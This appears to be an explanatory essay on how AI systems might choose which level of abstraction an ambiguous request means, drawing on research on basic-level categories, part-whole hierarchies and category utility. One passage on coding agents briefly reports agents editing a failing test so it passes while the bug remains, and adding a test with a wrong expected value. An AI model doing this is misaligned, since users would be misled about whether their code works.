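# How an AI System Should Decide Which Level of Abstraction a Request Means

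## Requests that leave their level open

The level of abstraction of a request, or its level for short, is how broad or narrow the requested thing is. "A dalmatian", "a dog" and "an animal" are at three different levels, and so are "a tyre", "a wheel" and "a car". People often use words that fit several levels when they mean only one. An AI system that searches, shops, plays music or edits files for them must still act at some level, and if it picks the wrong one, it can do careful work on something nobody wanted.

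Suppose a user is looking at a photo of a parked car. The user taps the front wheel and writes "find me another one of these". Any of the following would fit the words:

- a wheel, perhaps one of the same design
- a car
- a car of the same model
- any vehicle

Each of these is a reading, an interpretation of the request fixed at one level. The request is underspecified, meaning it lacks the information needed to select a single reading, and its level is open because the competing readings lie at different levels. The photo does not help much, because the wheel is part of the car and a finger on the wheel is also on the car. The grammar does not help much either, since English speakers say "one of these" about a hubcap or a hatchback. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, classify such cases as "scope" in their list of ways a question can be ambiguous. Their example is "Where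 did fighting happen in WWI?", which could ask for a continent, a front or a single battle.

### Kinds and parts

The four readings of the tap lie on two different hierarchies. Going from the wheel to the car moves up a part-whole hierarchy, while going from that model of car to cars in general, and on to vehicles, moves up a class hierarchy. Tversky and Hemenway (1984), in *Objects, Parts, and Categories*, also use cars to draw this contrast. Sedans and station wagons are kinds of automobile, while engines, wheels and doors are parts of one. The two hierarchies look alike on paper because both relations run in one direction only and form chains. But only in a class hierarchy does what is true of a higher level have to be true of the levels below it. If cars run on land, then every kind of car runs on land, but it doesn't follow that a car door does. People also make this distinction in ordinary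 speech. As Winston, Chaffin and Herrmann (1987) point out in *A Taxonomy of Part-Whole Relations*, a dalmatian is a dog, but nobody is tempted to say that a wheel is a kind of car.

For a system that has to return something, the difference has a practical side, and a little notation makes it plain. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregation Queries over Unstructured Text*, write a "find all" query as an entity type T plus a set of conditions. The answer, Ans(T), is every entity of type T in the collection that meets the conditions. Choosing a level then amounts to choosing T. If the system keeps the conditions fixed and moves T up the class hierarchy, the answer can only grow:

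Ans(this model of car) ⊆ Ans(car) ⊆ Ans(vehicle)

A user who wanted that model and got vehicles still has the right cars somewhere in the pile, among the buses and trucks. Moving T from part to whole swaps one set for another that shares no members with it:

Ans(wheel) ∩ Ans(car) = ∅

So "when in doubt, go broader" is a tolerable rule for kinds but a bad one for parts. Even for kinds, it works only when the system returns a long list. A user who says "another one" wants a single thing, and a single vehicle picked from the broad class may well be a bus instead of a car. Going broader sometimes works for parts, because a whole includes its parts. Someone who wants a song can reasonably be given the whole album, but it makes no sense to supply a car to someone who needs a wheel.

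The part-whole hierarchy also mixes different kinds of relation. Winston and his co-authors distinguish six that English speakers express with "part of", among them component and object (pedal and bike), member and collection (ship and fleet), and feature and activity (paying and shopping). Within a single relation, a part of a part is also part of the larger whole. This often fails when a chain mixes relations: Simpson's arm is part of Simpson, and Simpson is part of the Philosophy Department, but the arm is not part of the department. A system that works outward from the tapped spot therefore cannot treat every larger whole as a candidate. The tyre, the wheel and the car are plausible targets of the tap, but the taxi fleet the car belongs to is an unlikely one.

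*(Re)construing Meaning in NLP* (Trott, Chang and colleagues, 2020) uses "resolution" for both hierarchies, specificity (pug, dog, animal) and granularity (the leaves, branches or trees of a forest). The single term suits the paper's purpose of describing how speakers vary the detail in what they say. But a system that acts on a request needs to distinguish the two, because a mistake in one hierarchy gives the user different results from a mistake in the other.

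Only the class hierarchy has well-established names for its levels, which come from *Basic Objects in Natural Categories* (Rosch, Mervis and colleagues, 1976). The basic level is the middle level that people usually name first, such as "car" or "chair". The superordinate level is above it and includes categories such as "vehicle" and "furniture", whose members have few attributes in common. The subordinate level is below it and includes categories such as "sports car" and "kitchen chair", whose members share most of their attributes with neighbouring kinds. Rosch and her colleagues excluded categories whose items were parts of the only sensible superordinate, such as parts of the body or of buildings. Their levels can therefore rank "car" against "vehicle" or a particular model, but were never meant to rank it against "wheel".

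### Five ways to leave the level open

Pointing leaves the level in a part-whole hierarchy open, because a finger or a laser lands on one spot and every object that contains the spot is a candidate. *Augmenting speech transcripts of VR recordings with gaze, pointing, and visual context* (2025) describes a system that adds notes about gaze and gesture to transcripts of speech in virtual reality. The language model GPT-4 then works out what each expression refers to. For example, a speaker may aim the laser at the fridge while talking about the kitchen. If a written note says that the speaker is pointing at the fridge, GPT-4 can still infer the kitchen from the surrounding talk. However, the system's F1 score, which penalises both missed and false answers, was lower for places than for objects. The researchers suggest storing the scene as a hierarchy, with the faucet under the sink and the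 sink under the kitchen. That would give the system a list of candidates, though it would still have to choose among them.

A request that gives an example leaves open which level of the class hierarchy the user means. If somebody uploads a picture of a dalmatian and asks for "more like this", the picture fits dalmatians, dogs and animals equally well. The tapped wheel combines this problem with the previous one, because the tap leaves open both whether the user means the wheel or the car and how broad a class that object is an example of. The user could mean wheels of this design, any wheels, cars of this model or any cars.

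A third source of trouble is a part that has the same name as its whole. Many albums share a title with one of their songs, and the commands that Google lists for its smart speakers have the same form for both, "Play" followed by the name. In *Unable to play albums (or anything) through Google voice command*, a post on a music app's support forum, a user reports trying several phrasings to get Queen's album "A Kind of Magic" and getting versions of the song every time. In *How do I get Siri to play Bruce Springsteen The River (song)*, a listener reports the opposite problem. An Apple speaker played the album, even with "song" added at the end of the command. Another forum member suggested "Play the song The River by Bruce Springsteen", which worked. Two complaints cannot show how common either error is, but neither always playing the song nor always playing the album would have satisfied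 both people.

The same pair appears in databases. *PremiseSQL* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether models notice faults in the questions they have to turn into database queries, includes the question "What are all the titles?" for a database in which songs and albums each have a title column. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 replied that the question was ambiguous and then wrote a query that merged the two columns. The benchmark credited it for detecting the flaw but not for the query. The query's UNION operator also removes duplicates, so an album and its title song would become a single row, and the user couldn't tell from any row whether it stood for a song or an album.

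Speakers also use a general word for a specific thing. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) cites a question about a candidate's "required experience", put to a database that has one column for minimum years and another for preferred years. The phrase covers both, but the person asking probably means one of them. Taking every general word as permission to use the broadest class would therefore be a mistake. Rosch and her colleagues left "animal" out of their study partly because people so often say it when they mean "mammal". A general word can also carry an extra message. Tversky and Hemenway observe that "Put out the animal" conveys something more than the plain request "Put out the dog".

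The last of the five concerns tasks, where the user may name a step and mean a goal. For example, a user might tell a coding agent to "fix this test". A software test runs a piece of code and compares the result with an expected value. When it fails, either the code or the expected value is wrong. *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?* (2026) covers tests that need updating because the program has changed. In one of its cases, three coding agents correctly rewrote the expected text in three failing tests. The repair procedure in *ExecCritic* (2026) assumes instead that the code is wrong, and instructs the agent to repair the source code and leave the test files alone. Both are sensible ways to fix a failing test, but an agent that edits the test when the code is at fault will produce a passing test and keep the bug.

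An agent can also complete the requested step without achieving the user's goal. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), a study of 20,574 real coding sessions, describes a developer who asked for more test cases to make the tests "more comprehensive and robust". The agent added one that expected the year 1961 where the program returned 1936. The expected year was wrong, so the new test gave the developer less reason to trust the test set.

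Winston and his co-authors note that people find the relations behind the two hierarchies hardest to separate for activities and abstract nouns. They give the example of frying, which is both "part of" cooking and "a type of" cooking. Similarly, making a test pass can be one step in repairing a program or the whole repair.

### What the user has settled

In the cases so far, the user has one reading in mind and the words fail to convey it, but that is only one possibility. *How Systems Treat Intent* (Ram, Kumaran et al., 2026) reviews 198 papers on interactive AI systems from eleven human-computer interaction research venues and sorts the systems by what each one assumes the user wants. Two of its six "facets" of intent are relevant to the level of abstraction.

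The facet they call grain has three values. A distal intent specifies an end state and leaves the means to the system, a proximal intent specifies a concrete operation or setting, and a motor intent specifies the movements themselves, as when a user demonstrates clicks and keystrokes for the system to reproduce. "Fix this test" could express a distal intent to get a working program or a proximal intent to have the test file edited. Grain does not distinguish the four readings of the tap on the wheel, because all four describe an outcome and differ only in which thing the system should find. Their explicitness facet does not capture the ambiguity either, because it counts a pointed-at object as an explicit expression, one from which a system can read off what would satisfy the user. That is fair for a slider setting, but a tap on a wheel only fixes a spot in a picture, and at least two objects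 lie under that spot.

The gap facet is more useful here. It describes details the user has not specified. A gap is *underconstrained* when any reasonable choice would satisfy the user, *underexpressed* when the user has a specific answer in mind but has not conveyed it, and *indeterminate* when the user has not yet decided but would accept some options and reject others after seeing them. Three people might send the same tap and message. One needs any car-related picture to fill a slide, so a wheel would do as well as a van. Another has cracked a rim and needs a replacement. The third likes how the car looks but could not say whether that is because of the wheels or the whole design.

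The system can simply choose for the person with the slide. Ram and colleagues call this "default and edit", and their example is Sonora, a program for building three-dimensional soundscapes, which fills in details such as the volume and position of a new sound when the user's spoken command omits them. The driver with the cracked rim already has an answer in mind, so the system has to find it out by proposing an interpretation for the driver to correct, asking a diagnostic question, or offering a short list, which works only if it includes the right answer. The admirer is still undecided, so asking "the wheel or the car?" would force a choice too early, but showing a few wheels and a few cars side by side would help the person decide. Systems built for undecided users generally generate candidates or ask open-ended questions, and let a preference form along the way.

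This matching of condition to response rests on an argument and a review of existing designs. Ram and colleagues did not test whether a matched response serves people better than a mismatched one. They coded what each design assumes about its users, since a paper about a system does not reveal what its users were thinking. They also reviewed only open-ended creative work such as writing, coding and design, which excludes tasks like searching for car parts. The line between the first two conditions is unclear, because they count a gap as underconstrained even when the user never thought about the detail, and such a user may still object to the result. Existing systems also do not fit the scheme neatly, since in all three conditions most of those reviewed show the user something and wait for a reaction.

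The distinction still matters for the choice of level because it explains how the same response can suit one user and annoy another. It is hard to apply, though, because the slide-maker, the driver and the admirer all send the same tap and the same six words. The system has to judge the user's state as well as the likely reading, but most of the systems in the review use a single mechanism whatever that state is.

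The system can respond in four ways. It can default to the level people usually name and look for a car. It can infer the level from context, such as an earlier message about a cracked rim. It can offer several readings at once, with wheels and cars in the same reply. Or it can ask the user a clarifying question before it searches. The first two are forms of committing, which means acting on one reading without checking it first, though the system can still tell the user which reading it chose.

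## The case for defaulting to the level people usually name

The simplest of the four responses is to act at the basic level unless something points to another level. A system following this rule would respond to the tap on the wheel by finding a car, without insisting on the same model or offering a bus. The rule only chooses among kinds of thing, so the system must already have decided that the user means the car and not the wheel.

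Within that limit, the case is strong. Nearly everyone who sees a familiar object calls it by the same name, and that name is nearly always at the basic level. There is also a good explanation of why that level should be more useful than the ones just above and below it. A system that defaults to it can do so without knowing the user's history or asking an extra question, and it starts from the category that probably came to the user's mind first.

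### What people call things

The most direct evidence is a naming task, the tenth of twelve experiments by Rosch and colleagues. It used colour pictures of 54 objects from nine class hierarchies, such as furniture, chair and kitchen chair. Students looked through a packet of pictures, then went back and wrote each object's name under its picture.

The packets came in three versions. One held nine pictures, one from each hierarchy, so "vehicle" or "furniture" would have been enough to tell them apart. Another held 27, including a car, a bus and a truck, so telling every picture apart required basic-level names. The largest held all 54, including two kinds of car that a student could distinguish only by writing something like "sports car" and "four-door sedan". The results were almost identical across the three packets, though the names should have differed if people fit them to what the surroundings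 require.

| Pictures in the packet | Superordinate names | Basic-level names | Subordinate names | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 532 | 5 | 2 |
| 27 | 0 | 533 | 4 | 2 |
| 54 | 1 | 530 | 5 | 4 |

Altogether, 1,595 of the 1,618 names were basic-level ones, or 98.6%.

Rosch and her colleagues checked two simpler explanations for this and found evidence against both. The first is that basic-level words come to mind sooner because they are more common. The researchers had word counts for 15 pairs of a basic-level name and its superordinate. In nine of them the superordinate was more frequent, but students were no more likely to use it in those cases. The second explanation is that students did not know the alternatives. A separate group judged statements such as "This is an X" with superordinate names and made no errors. Another group saw the two subordinates of a category side by side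 and had to pick the one that matched a printed name. Outside the plants and animals, they made no errors on 16 of the 18 pairs, so not knowing names like "claw hammer" is unlikely to explain why the other students wrote "hammer".

Young children name things the same way. When 30 three-year-olds each named nine of the pictures, 269 of the 270 names were at the basic level. Even their mistakes were basic-level names, such as "blueberries" for grapes. The researchers also interviewed four people fluent in American Sign Language, which has fewer fixed signs for objects than English has words. Excluding trees, fish and birds, they found consistent signs for 90% of the basic-level categories, compared with 33% of the superordinates and 8% of the subordinates. This part of the work had only four informants and the researchers called it speculative, but its results are consistent with the children's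 naming.

The 98.6% figure comes from a selected set of objects. The researchers wanted hierarchies with clear levels, so they kept only objects for which five judges agreed on the superordinate and could all list the same two or more common subordinates. Hammers and chairs meet those criteria easily. Agreement would presumably be lower for a photo from somebody's phone, which may show several things at once or a thing with no settled name. For common objects, though, it is hard to imagine a much stronger result.

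### What members of a category share

Agreement on a name would be of little use to a system if the category behind the name were arbitrary. In their first experiment, Rosch and her colleagues asked what the members of each category have in common. They took 90 object names from the same nine hierarchies and showed each of 200 students nine names, all at one level. The students had under two minutes per name to write down every attribute that came to mind. Twenty students saw each name, and the researchers counted an attribute only if at least six of those students listed it.

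For "furniture", only three attributes passed. The basic-level categories below it (table, lamp and chair) averaged 9.0, and the subordinate categories below those, such as "kitchen chair" and "floor lamp", averaged 10.3. Going from furniture to the basic level therefore added six shared attributes, while going one level further added little more than one. Seven judges then reviewed the lists, and the researchers changed an entry only when all seven agreed. After that, furniture had no shared attributes, the basic level had 7.0 and the subordinate level had 7.8.

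Vehicles are a partial exception, which complicates the example of the tapped car. The judged averages were 1 attribute for vehicles in general, 11.7 for cars, buses and trucks, and 16.8 for particular kinds such as sports cars. The first step down still adds more attributes, but the second adds about five, more than in any other hierarchy in the study. Someone who asks for another car therefore has more reason to care which kind they get than someone who asks for another chair.

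The kind of attribute also changes with the level. Outside the biological hierarchies, seven in ten of the attributes students listed for superordinate categories described a very general function, such as "you wear it" for clothing. The attributes added at the basic level were nouns and adjectives. A chair, for example, has legs, a seat and a back. Almost all of those added at the subordinate level were adjectives, such as "large" and "soft" for a living-room chair, and a kitchen chair had no additional attributes.

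A second experiment is more relevant to requests because it examined how people use objects. Students described the movements they make when using an object, and the researchers counted the movements that several students put at the same point in the sequence. There was one such movement for furniture in general, an average of 11.7 for chairs, tables and lamps, and 12.3 for more specific kinds of each. For vehicles the figures were 1, 18.0 and 18.2. People get into and drive a sports car in much the same way as a sedan, but few movements are common to vehicles in general. This is perhaps the best practical argument for the default. If a user wants an object in order to use it, another member of the basic-level category will usually do, whereas another member of the superordinate category may be useless.

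People also recognise objects at this level first. Rosch and her colleagues had 45 students listen to a name and then press a key to say whether it fitted a photo that appeared half a second later. A third heard only superordinate names, a third only basic-level names, and a third only subordinate names. When the name was correct, the average response took 535 milliseconds at the basic level, 591 at the superordinate and 659 at the subordinate. Some of the delay for subordinates may come from the length of phrases like "cross-cutting hand saw", but length can't explain why "furniture" was slower than "chair". In another experiment, students had to say which side of a card a partly hidden object had flashed up on. They were right 81% of the time with no name, 90% after hearing the basic-level name and 88% after the subordinate one. After the superordinate name they were right only 69% of the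 time, apparently because people can't picture furniture in general.

### Trees, fish and birds

In the students' attribute lists, "tree", "fish" and "bird" followed the same pattern as "chair", so the researchers treated them as basic from then on. This surprised them, because anthropologists' work on how people classify plants and animals had led them to expect a basic level at roughly the biological genus, such as maple, trout or eagle. Students gave nine shared attributes for "tree" and only 10.3 on average for maples, birches and oaks. They gave 11 for "bird" and an average of 14.7 for specific kinds of bird.

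Medin and Waxman, in *Conceptual organization*, call the mismatch with the anthropologists' findings "a deep puzzle" and discuss several possible explanations. City students may know too little about nature to see what distinguishes a maple from other trees, and expertise does affect which level is basic. Industrial societies may also have fewer distinct species around them, so coarser categories are good enough. Or the anthropologists and psychologists may have measured different things, since the anthropologists relied on naming and other evidence from language, while the psychologists used more perceptual tasks.

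The surprise makes some of the naming evidence a little circular. A third of the 54 pictures showed trees, fish or birds, and for those the researchers had moved the basic level to fit their results before reporting that people name things at the basic level. But they had fixed the level in advance for the other 36 pictures, and the whole table has so few exceptions that the result for those pictures cannot be much different.

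A system has to know which words people actually use, because it cannot find the basic level by counting steps in a taxonomy. "Maple" and "chair" can both be one step below a superordinate, yet people call a maple a "tree" and a chair a "chair."

### Why one level should win

Rosch and colleagues explain the basic level as a compromise between information and economy in any set of categories. Finer categories let a person predict more about an object from its category, but there is no point in telling things apart when the difference does not matter for the purpose at hand. In a later chapter, *Principles of Categorization*, Rosch sums this up as "maximum information with the least cognitive effort". The basic level is therefore the broadest level at which a category's members still have a lot in common.

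Rosch and her colleagues made this more exact with cue validity, the probability that an object belongs to a category given that it has a particular cue. Feathers are a highly valid cue for birds, while being brown is a poor one. The researchers defined a category's cue validity as the sum of these values over its attributes, and proposed that the sum is highest at the basic level. Superordinates should score low because their members share few attributes. Subordinates should score low because their attributes are poor cues, as with kitchen chairs, which have seats but share that attribute with every other kind of chair.

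The researchers admit in a footnote that if category cue validity were a true probability, the broadest category would always score highest. Every car is a vehicle, so an object with any given cue is at least as likely to be a vehicle as a car. They reply that category cue validity is a psychological quantity that reflects how many cues are available and how rarely they mislead, and ignores how common each category is. This reply saves the idea but leaves no definite calculation for checking the claim.

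Corter and Gluck (1992), in *Explaining Basic Categories*, supplied a measure. They start from the same problem and add the opposite one. Category validity, the probability that an object has a feature given that it belongs to the category, tends to be highest for the narrowest category, because its members vary least. A workable measure has to combine both considerations.

Theirs starts from a guessing game. A person has to guess whether an unseen object has a feature *f*. Knowing only how common the feature is, people tend to guess "yes" about as often as it occurs, that is, with probability P(f). The object really has the feature with the same probability, so the chance of correctly guessing that it does is P(f)². Now somebody tells the guesser that the object belongs to category *c*. By the same reasoning the chance becomes P(f|c)², where P(f|c) is the share of the category's members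 that have the feature. The gain is the difference between the two squares. Adding up the gains over all features, and multiplying by how often the category comes up at all, gives what Corter and Gluck call category utility:

CU(c) = P(c) × Σ [P(f|c)² − P(f)²]

The sum favours narrow categories and the factor P(c) favours broad ones, so the highest score can fall in the middle.

For example, suppose a collection has 16 photos, eight of buildings, four of buses and four of cars. Two of the cars are the same model as the one in the user's photo. There are five features to predict. All eight vehicles travel on roads. Only the cars have a boot, seat about five people and fit in a home garage. Only the two cars of the user's model have a certain grille.

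For "car", P(c) is 4/16, or 0.25. Travelling on roads contributes 1² − 0.5² = 0.75, because all cars do it and half the collection does. Each of the three features that only cars have contributes 1² − 0.25² = 0.9375. The grille contributes 0.5² − 0.125², or about 0.23. These add up to 3.80, and multiplying by P(c) gives 0.95. The same steps give the other two rows of the table, which also shows the sums of cue validities and category validities.

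| Category | Share of photos | Sum of cue validities | Sum of category validities | Gain per object | Category utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 1/2 | 5.00 | 2.75 | 1.36 | 0.68 |
| Car | 1/4 | 4.50 | 4.50 | 3.80 | 0.95 |
| This model | 1/8 | 2.75 | 5.00 | 4.55 | 0.57 |

As expected, cue validity is highest for "vehicle" and category validity is highest for "this model", but category utility is highest for "car". This is because moving from vehicle to car nearly triples what one can predict about an object (see the column of gains), which more than makes up for covering half as many objects. Moving from car to model halves the number of objects again but improves the prediction by only a fifth.

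The formula does not guarantee that the middle level scores highest. If cars had only one feature of their own instead of three, "vehicle" would score slightly higher, 0.49 to 0.48. The result also depends on what else is in the collection. On a site that lists only cars, a user learns nothing from being told that an item is a car, so the category utility of "car" is zero.

Corter and Gluck tested the measure on attribute lists from the Rosch study for fruit, furniture and musical instruments. For furniture, the average category utility was 0.84 at the subordinate level, 1.54 at the basic level and 0 at the superordinate level. In all nine cases, three per hierarchy, the basic-level category scored higher than the ones above and below it. This result is weaker than it looks, because they had used the superordinate as the whole collection, so its score had to be zero. When they added an invented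 rival superordinate to contrast with "furniture" or "fruit", the basic level scored highest in only five of the nine cases. They point out that the rival shared no features with the original, which probably inflated the superordinates' scores. When they let "fruit" share two of its features with the rival, the basic level again scored highest for apples and peaches, but not for grapes.

The tests on invented categories are more convincing. Murphy and Smith taught people names for made-up tools at three levels, and people were fastest to confirm the middle one. Category utility was also highest there, at 0.47, compared with 0.30 at the level below and 0.31 at the level above. Hoffmann and Ziessler built three sets of drawings, in which the easiest level was the top one in the first set, the middle one in the second and the bottom one in the third. Category utility was highest at the easiest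 level in each set, with one tie. The learners had no earlier experience of these categories, so the pattern of shared features must be enough to make one level easier than the rest.

The measure counts every feature equally. Corter and Gluck note that one could weight features by importance, but when a system receives a request, it doesn't know what weights the user would give them. The grille matters more than the boot, the seats and the garage to a user who tapped the photo because of it.

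### Whether models name things the same way

If a model already labels objects at the basic level, the default takes no extra work to build, because the system can label the tapped object and search for that label. Sawyer, Roberts and Moore (2025), in *Basic Category Usage in Vision Language Models*, tested whether two small open models, Llama 3.2 Vision 11B and Molmo 7B-D, label objects this way. They used 28,250 photos, 50 from each of 565 everyday categories, and prompted the models to "describe the main subject in this image in minimal words". Llama's reply contained the category's name in 60% of cases and Molmo's in 52%.

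Sawyer and colleagues set the threshold at 50%, reasoning that the basic-level name is by definition the one people use most often. Molmo barely exceeds it. Both models look far less consistent than the students, at 98.6%, but the comparison is unfair because matching words is a crude test. It counts synonyms and misidentifications alike as misses, and would presumably count "sports car" as a hit for "car". The request for minimal words also matters, because without it the models wrote long descriptions that mixed levels, such as "passenger plane" followed by "plane", and showed no clear preference.

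The researchers also looked for two finer patterns found in people. Both models used basic-level names more for living things than for other objects (64% against 58% for Llama, 55% against 51% for Molmo). Both used them less when told to answer as an expert, with Llama falling to 54% and Molmo to 49%. These differences are small, and under the expert prompt the models used part of their 30-token limit to state their profession, which may have cut some answers short.

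*Specificity-aware reinforcement learning for fine-grained open-world classification* (Angheben, Berasi et al., 2026) tested a somewhat later model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on a task closer to the tapped car. The model had to name the main object in photos with very specific labels, such as a car's make, model and year. A second model graded the answers. Most were correct but broad, like "dog" for a samoyed, and almost 75% of the answers for cars and aircraft were much broader than the label. The grades don't distinguish "car" from "vehicle", so they are evidence that the model tends to use general names, but not that it favors the basic level.

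The model could often give more specific names than it usually did. When Angheben and colleagues took the best of 64 attempts at each photo, the answers were considerably more specific and more often correct. They suspect that the model favours general names because these are more frequent in its training data. If so, its preference resembles people's but has a different cause, since word frequency did not explain the students' choices. Telling the model to be specific produced narrower names but more wrong ones. This also supports the default, because a system that uses "car" is less likely to search for the wrong thing altogether. However, all three models are well behind the systems people now use, and the percentages may not carry over.

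### From naming to meaning

All this evidence is about what people or models call an object in a picture. It doesn't establish what a person wants when making a request, since someone who calls the object a car may not want just any car.

Rosch gives some reason to think that requests usually mean the level people usually name. On her account, the basic level is the one that suits how people use, think about or name an object in most situations where it occurs, and people who are given no context assume a normal one. She supports this with a pilot study in which students listed the events of their day. The steps of those events involved objects at the basic level. Getting dressed, for example, means putting on pants, a sweater and shoes. Instructions are hard to follow if they use more general terms, and a story that uses more specific ones sounds like satire or snobbery. If requests come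 out of the same everyday activities, they should mostly concern the basic level too.

But Rosch also describes a man in a furniture store about to buy a chair. Surrounded by chairs, he will obviously think and speak about them at a level other than "chair". A user who asks a system to find something is often in the same position. The level can also change with the task even when the people are much the same. Medin and Waxman describe experiments in which undergraduates learned that, say, downy woodpeckers have a certain enzyme, and judged how likely it was that all woodpeckers, all birds or all animals have it. Their confidence fell most sharply between woodpeckers and birds. The important level for judging what else would share a property was therefore "woodpecker", one level below "bird", which had been the basic level for students in naming.

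The naming experiment itself contains a warning. Students whose packet held two kinds of car still wrote "car" under both, although the word could not tell them apart. Nobody was there to read the names and act on them, which may have made a difference. But if users do the same, then one who wants a sports car and one who wants any car will often send the same word. In terms of probability:

P(level meant | words) ∝ P(words | level meant) × P(level meant)

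When people would use the same words whichever level they meant, the first factor on the right is the same for every level and cancels out, leaving only the last factor, the share of such requests in which users mean each level. "One of these" is an extreme case, since it contains no name. None of these experiments measured that share, so the default also depends on the premise that when people ask for a thing and give no other clue, they mean the basic level more often than any other.

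## Where the basic level shifts or gives no answer

Most of the evidence for the default came from students looking at common, typical objects in which they had no special interest, but many users and requests are different. A birdwatcher may use narrower names than a student would, and people don't think of the word "bird" as readily when they see a penguin as when they see a robin. The default can still work in these cases, because the object has a usual name that a system could learn. A tap on a wheel or an instruction to fix a test is a bigger problem, because the original research left out parts of objects, and psychologists have studied actions much less than objects.

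### Experts

One participant in the experiments by Rosch and colleagues was a former airplane mechanic. For most of the others, "airplane" seemed to be the basic level. The mechanic could list many more attributes, used different movements for the engines of different planes, and pictured planes from underneath instead of from the side or above. But he considered a single-engine and a twin-engine Cessna much alike, and he could take the ordinary person's view and list what all airplanes have in common.

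Tanaka and Taylor (1991) tested the idea in *Object Categories and Expertise*. For each of three experiments, they recruited 12 dog experts and 12 birdwatchers, all with at least ten years' experience, and tested everyone on both dogs and birds. Each person was an expert on half the material and a novice on the other half, so differences in age, education or motivation could not explain the results.

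In the first experiment, participants had two minutes per name to list attributes. The researchers counted only new ones, so "has wings" counted for "bird" but not again for "robin". Judges then sorted the attributes into behaviours, parts, and dimensions such as colour and size. The averages for these three types add up to about 8.2 new attributes for "bird" and 5.9 for a particular species from the dog experts, and about 8.0 for each from the birdwatchers. The birdwatchers' extra knowledge was almost all about particular species.

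The second experiment is more relevant to choosing a default because it tested naming. Participants saw four birds and four dogs mixed in with 78 other pictures and had to name each object as quickly as possible. In their own field, they used subordinate names such as "robin" or "beagle" 57% of the time and basic-level names 43% of the time. Outside it, the figures were 21% and 76%, and nobody used the name "animal" in either case.

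The two groups of experts also differed. Birdwatchers named the species 74% of the time, but dog experts named the breed only 40% of the time. Tanaka and Taylor attribute this to what each group does. A birdwatcher's main skill is identifying species quickly, whereas dog experts mostly train, groom or breed one or two breeds. Only one of the dog experts had worked directly with a breed in the pictures. A system would therefore need to know what its users do with a kind of thing as well as how much they know about it.

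The third experiment measured how long people took to confirm that a name fitted a picture.

| Who judged which pictures | Subordinate name | Basic-level name | "Animal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog experts, dogs | 608 ms | 630 ms | 753 ms |
| Birdwatchers, birds | 635 ms | 616 ms | 704 ms |
| Dog experts, birds | 824 ms | 737 ms | 826 ms |
| Birdwatchers, dogs | 731 ms | 638 ms | 665 ms |

Both groups were clearly fastest at the basic level outside their field, as Rosch's students had been, but about equally fast at the basic and subordinate levels within their field.

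Tanaka and Taylor concluded that expertise makes the subordinate level easier to reach but does not create a second basic level. Even for a dog expert, "dog" is still the broadest category whose members have similar overall shapes. Johnson and Mervis (1997) likewise found that experts gain access to narrower levels while the original basic level keeps its status. In a later review, Tanaka and Philibert (2022), in *The Expertise of Perception*, describe the change as a "downward shift" and distinguish a "structural" basic level, which depends on which things look alike, from a "psychological" one, which depends on the observer's experience and intentions. The default has to use the psychological one, because its only justification is that people usually name things at that level.

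A defender of the default can reply that it needs only a small correction. The shift goes only downwards, so a system never has to consider "animal". Experts also keep using the ordinary word, and dog experts used "dog" more often than any breed name. And if other experts can take the ordinary person's view as easily as the mechanic did, they may do so when writing to a general-purpose assistant. Tanaka and Taylor's participants came from dog and birdwatching clubs and may have guessed why they were recruited, although the 78 other pictures were included to make that less likely.

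This is a fair reply for people with a recognised specialism, but expertise is often much narrower. Rosch and her colleagues imagined an antique dealer who sees Chippendale and Hepplewhite chairs as quite different things but sees ordinary kitchen chairs as just chairs. Tanaka and Taylor suggest that someone who owns a collie probably says "collie" for that breed and "dog" for the rest. Sometimes the expertise covers a single object. Tanaka and Philibert describe experiments in which people recognised famous landmarks, such as the Leaning Tower of Pisa, faster as individuals than as members of a category, such as towers. Whole communities can differ too. Shown pictures of common plants, children from an American city said "tree" where Tzeltal Maya children in Mexico gave the equivalent of "oak". A setting that marks a user as an expert would be too crude to capture these differences. Someone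 who collects one make of car may mean the exact model when tapping a car of that make, but any car at all when tapping another.

### Penguins and racing cars

For some objects, everybody uses a name narrower than the basic-level one. Jolicoeur, Gluck and Kosslyn (1984) introduced the term "entry point" for the level at which a person first matches an object to something in memory. For most objects the entry point is the basic level, but they found exceptions among unusual members of a category. People recognise a penguin as a penguin faster than as a bird.

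Murphy and Brownell (1985) offered an explanation, which Tanaka and Taylor adopt. People reach a category easily when it is both specific, so that it tells them a lot about its members, and distinctive, so that its members look unlike those of neighbouring categories. For a robin, "bird" is the best compromise between the two, because robins look much like other small birds. "Penguin" is as specific as "robin" but far more distinctive, and penguins are also unlike what people expect of a bird. The same account covers expertise, because birdwatchers know so many features that set robins apart that "robin" becomes distinctive for them, much as "penguin" is for everyone.

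Rosch and her colleagues had expected something like this. They suggested that bean bag chairs may form their own basic-level category, at the same level as "chair", because they differ so much from ordinary chairs in shape and in how people sit on them. They also expected this to affect the names people give freely, although the evidence from Jolicoeur and from Murphy and Brownell is about speed.

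The default copes well with unusual objects, because the system can use the name most people would give the particular object instead of a fixed level in a taxonomy. If the user taps a racing car, the system looks for racing cars. This requires good data on what people call things, but no information about the user. However, unusualness is a matter of degree. A racing car is clearly unusual enough to need its own name, but a convertible may not be, and a system that handles many uncommon objects will often lack the data to decide.

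### When "animal" comes first

Whether people recognise objects at the basic level first depends on how much time they have. That early recognition was part of the case for the basic level.

Rogers and Patterson (2007), in *Object categorization*, studied people with semantic dementia, a brain disease that gradually destroys knowledge of what words and objects mean. These patients were more accurate with broad categories such as "animal" than with basic-level ones such as "dog". Healthy people showed the same reversal when they had to answer very quickly. Rogers, Watling and colleagues (2025), in *A basic-level disadvantage for speeded category-verification*, also report that the basic level does worse under time pressure. Macé and colleagues (2009) found that people shown briefly flashed photos could tell that a picture contained an animal at least as quickly as they could tell that it contained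 a dog or a bird.

The reversal is a problem for one explanation of the basic level, on which an object first activates "dog" and only then, through "dog", the broader "animal". If that were right, patients who could no longer recognise a dog as a dog should not be able to recognise it as an animal either. It seems more likely that coarse information arrives early and survives damage well, while finer information takes longer. An experiment by Jolicoeur and his colleagues is consistent with this. People were slower and less accurate at judging narrow categories such as "collie" when they saw photos for 75 milliseconds instead of a full second, presumably because they had too little time to take in the details. Close and Pothos (2012), in *Object Categorization*, explain the reversal differently, in terms of simplicity, but accept that it occurs in both patients and healthy people.

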